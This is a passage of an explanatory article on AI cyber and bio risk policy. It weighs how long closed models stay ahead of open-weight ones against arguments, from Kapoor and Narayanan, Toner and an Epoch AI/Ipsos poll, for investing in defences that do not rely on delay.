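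Defenders have until criminals can get a model that is good enough to do harm, however far the frontier has moved by then. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind closed models with similar cyberattack skills, which gives defenders that long to prepare. It warns that this lag may not hold for the large jump in hacking ability it saw in April 2026.

Critics object that a lead of months is too short to prepare defences. Hospitals, schools and small government agencies often run old software and have few security staff. Attackers can also move quickly, as when GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's published security fixes into attacks before users had received the update. Vaccines take longer still. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccines about 11 months later, in December.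 That was a record, and most people had not yet received a dose.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute paper, Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should rely less on delay. If controls hold followers back by a few months at most, they argue, the money and effort should go into defences that work no matter who has the model. Their examples include rewards for people who report software flaws, AI-assisted security tests for hospitals and power grids, and checks on orders of dangerous biological materials. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat a strategy that relies on delay.

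Toner largely agrees with them about defences and admits that her own approach might fail. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances very quickly or several dangers arrive at once. She still prefers using the buffer to trying to prevent access indefinitely.

Epoch AI and Ipsos polled American adults about hacking, fraud and similar incidents in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and again in September, and found no detectable increase. Three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals would miss an attack on a company or a power grid, but the result is some evidence that defenders were keeping up while the strongest models were still closed.
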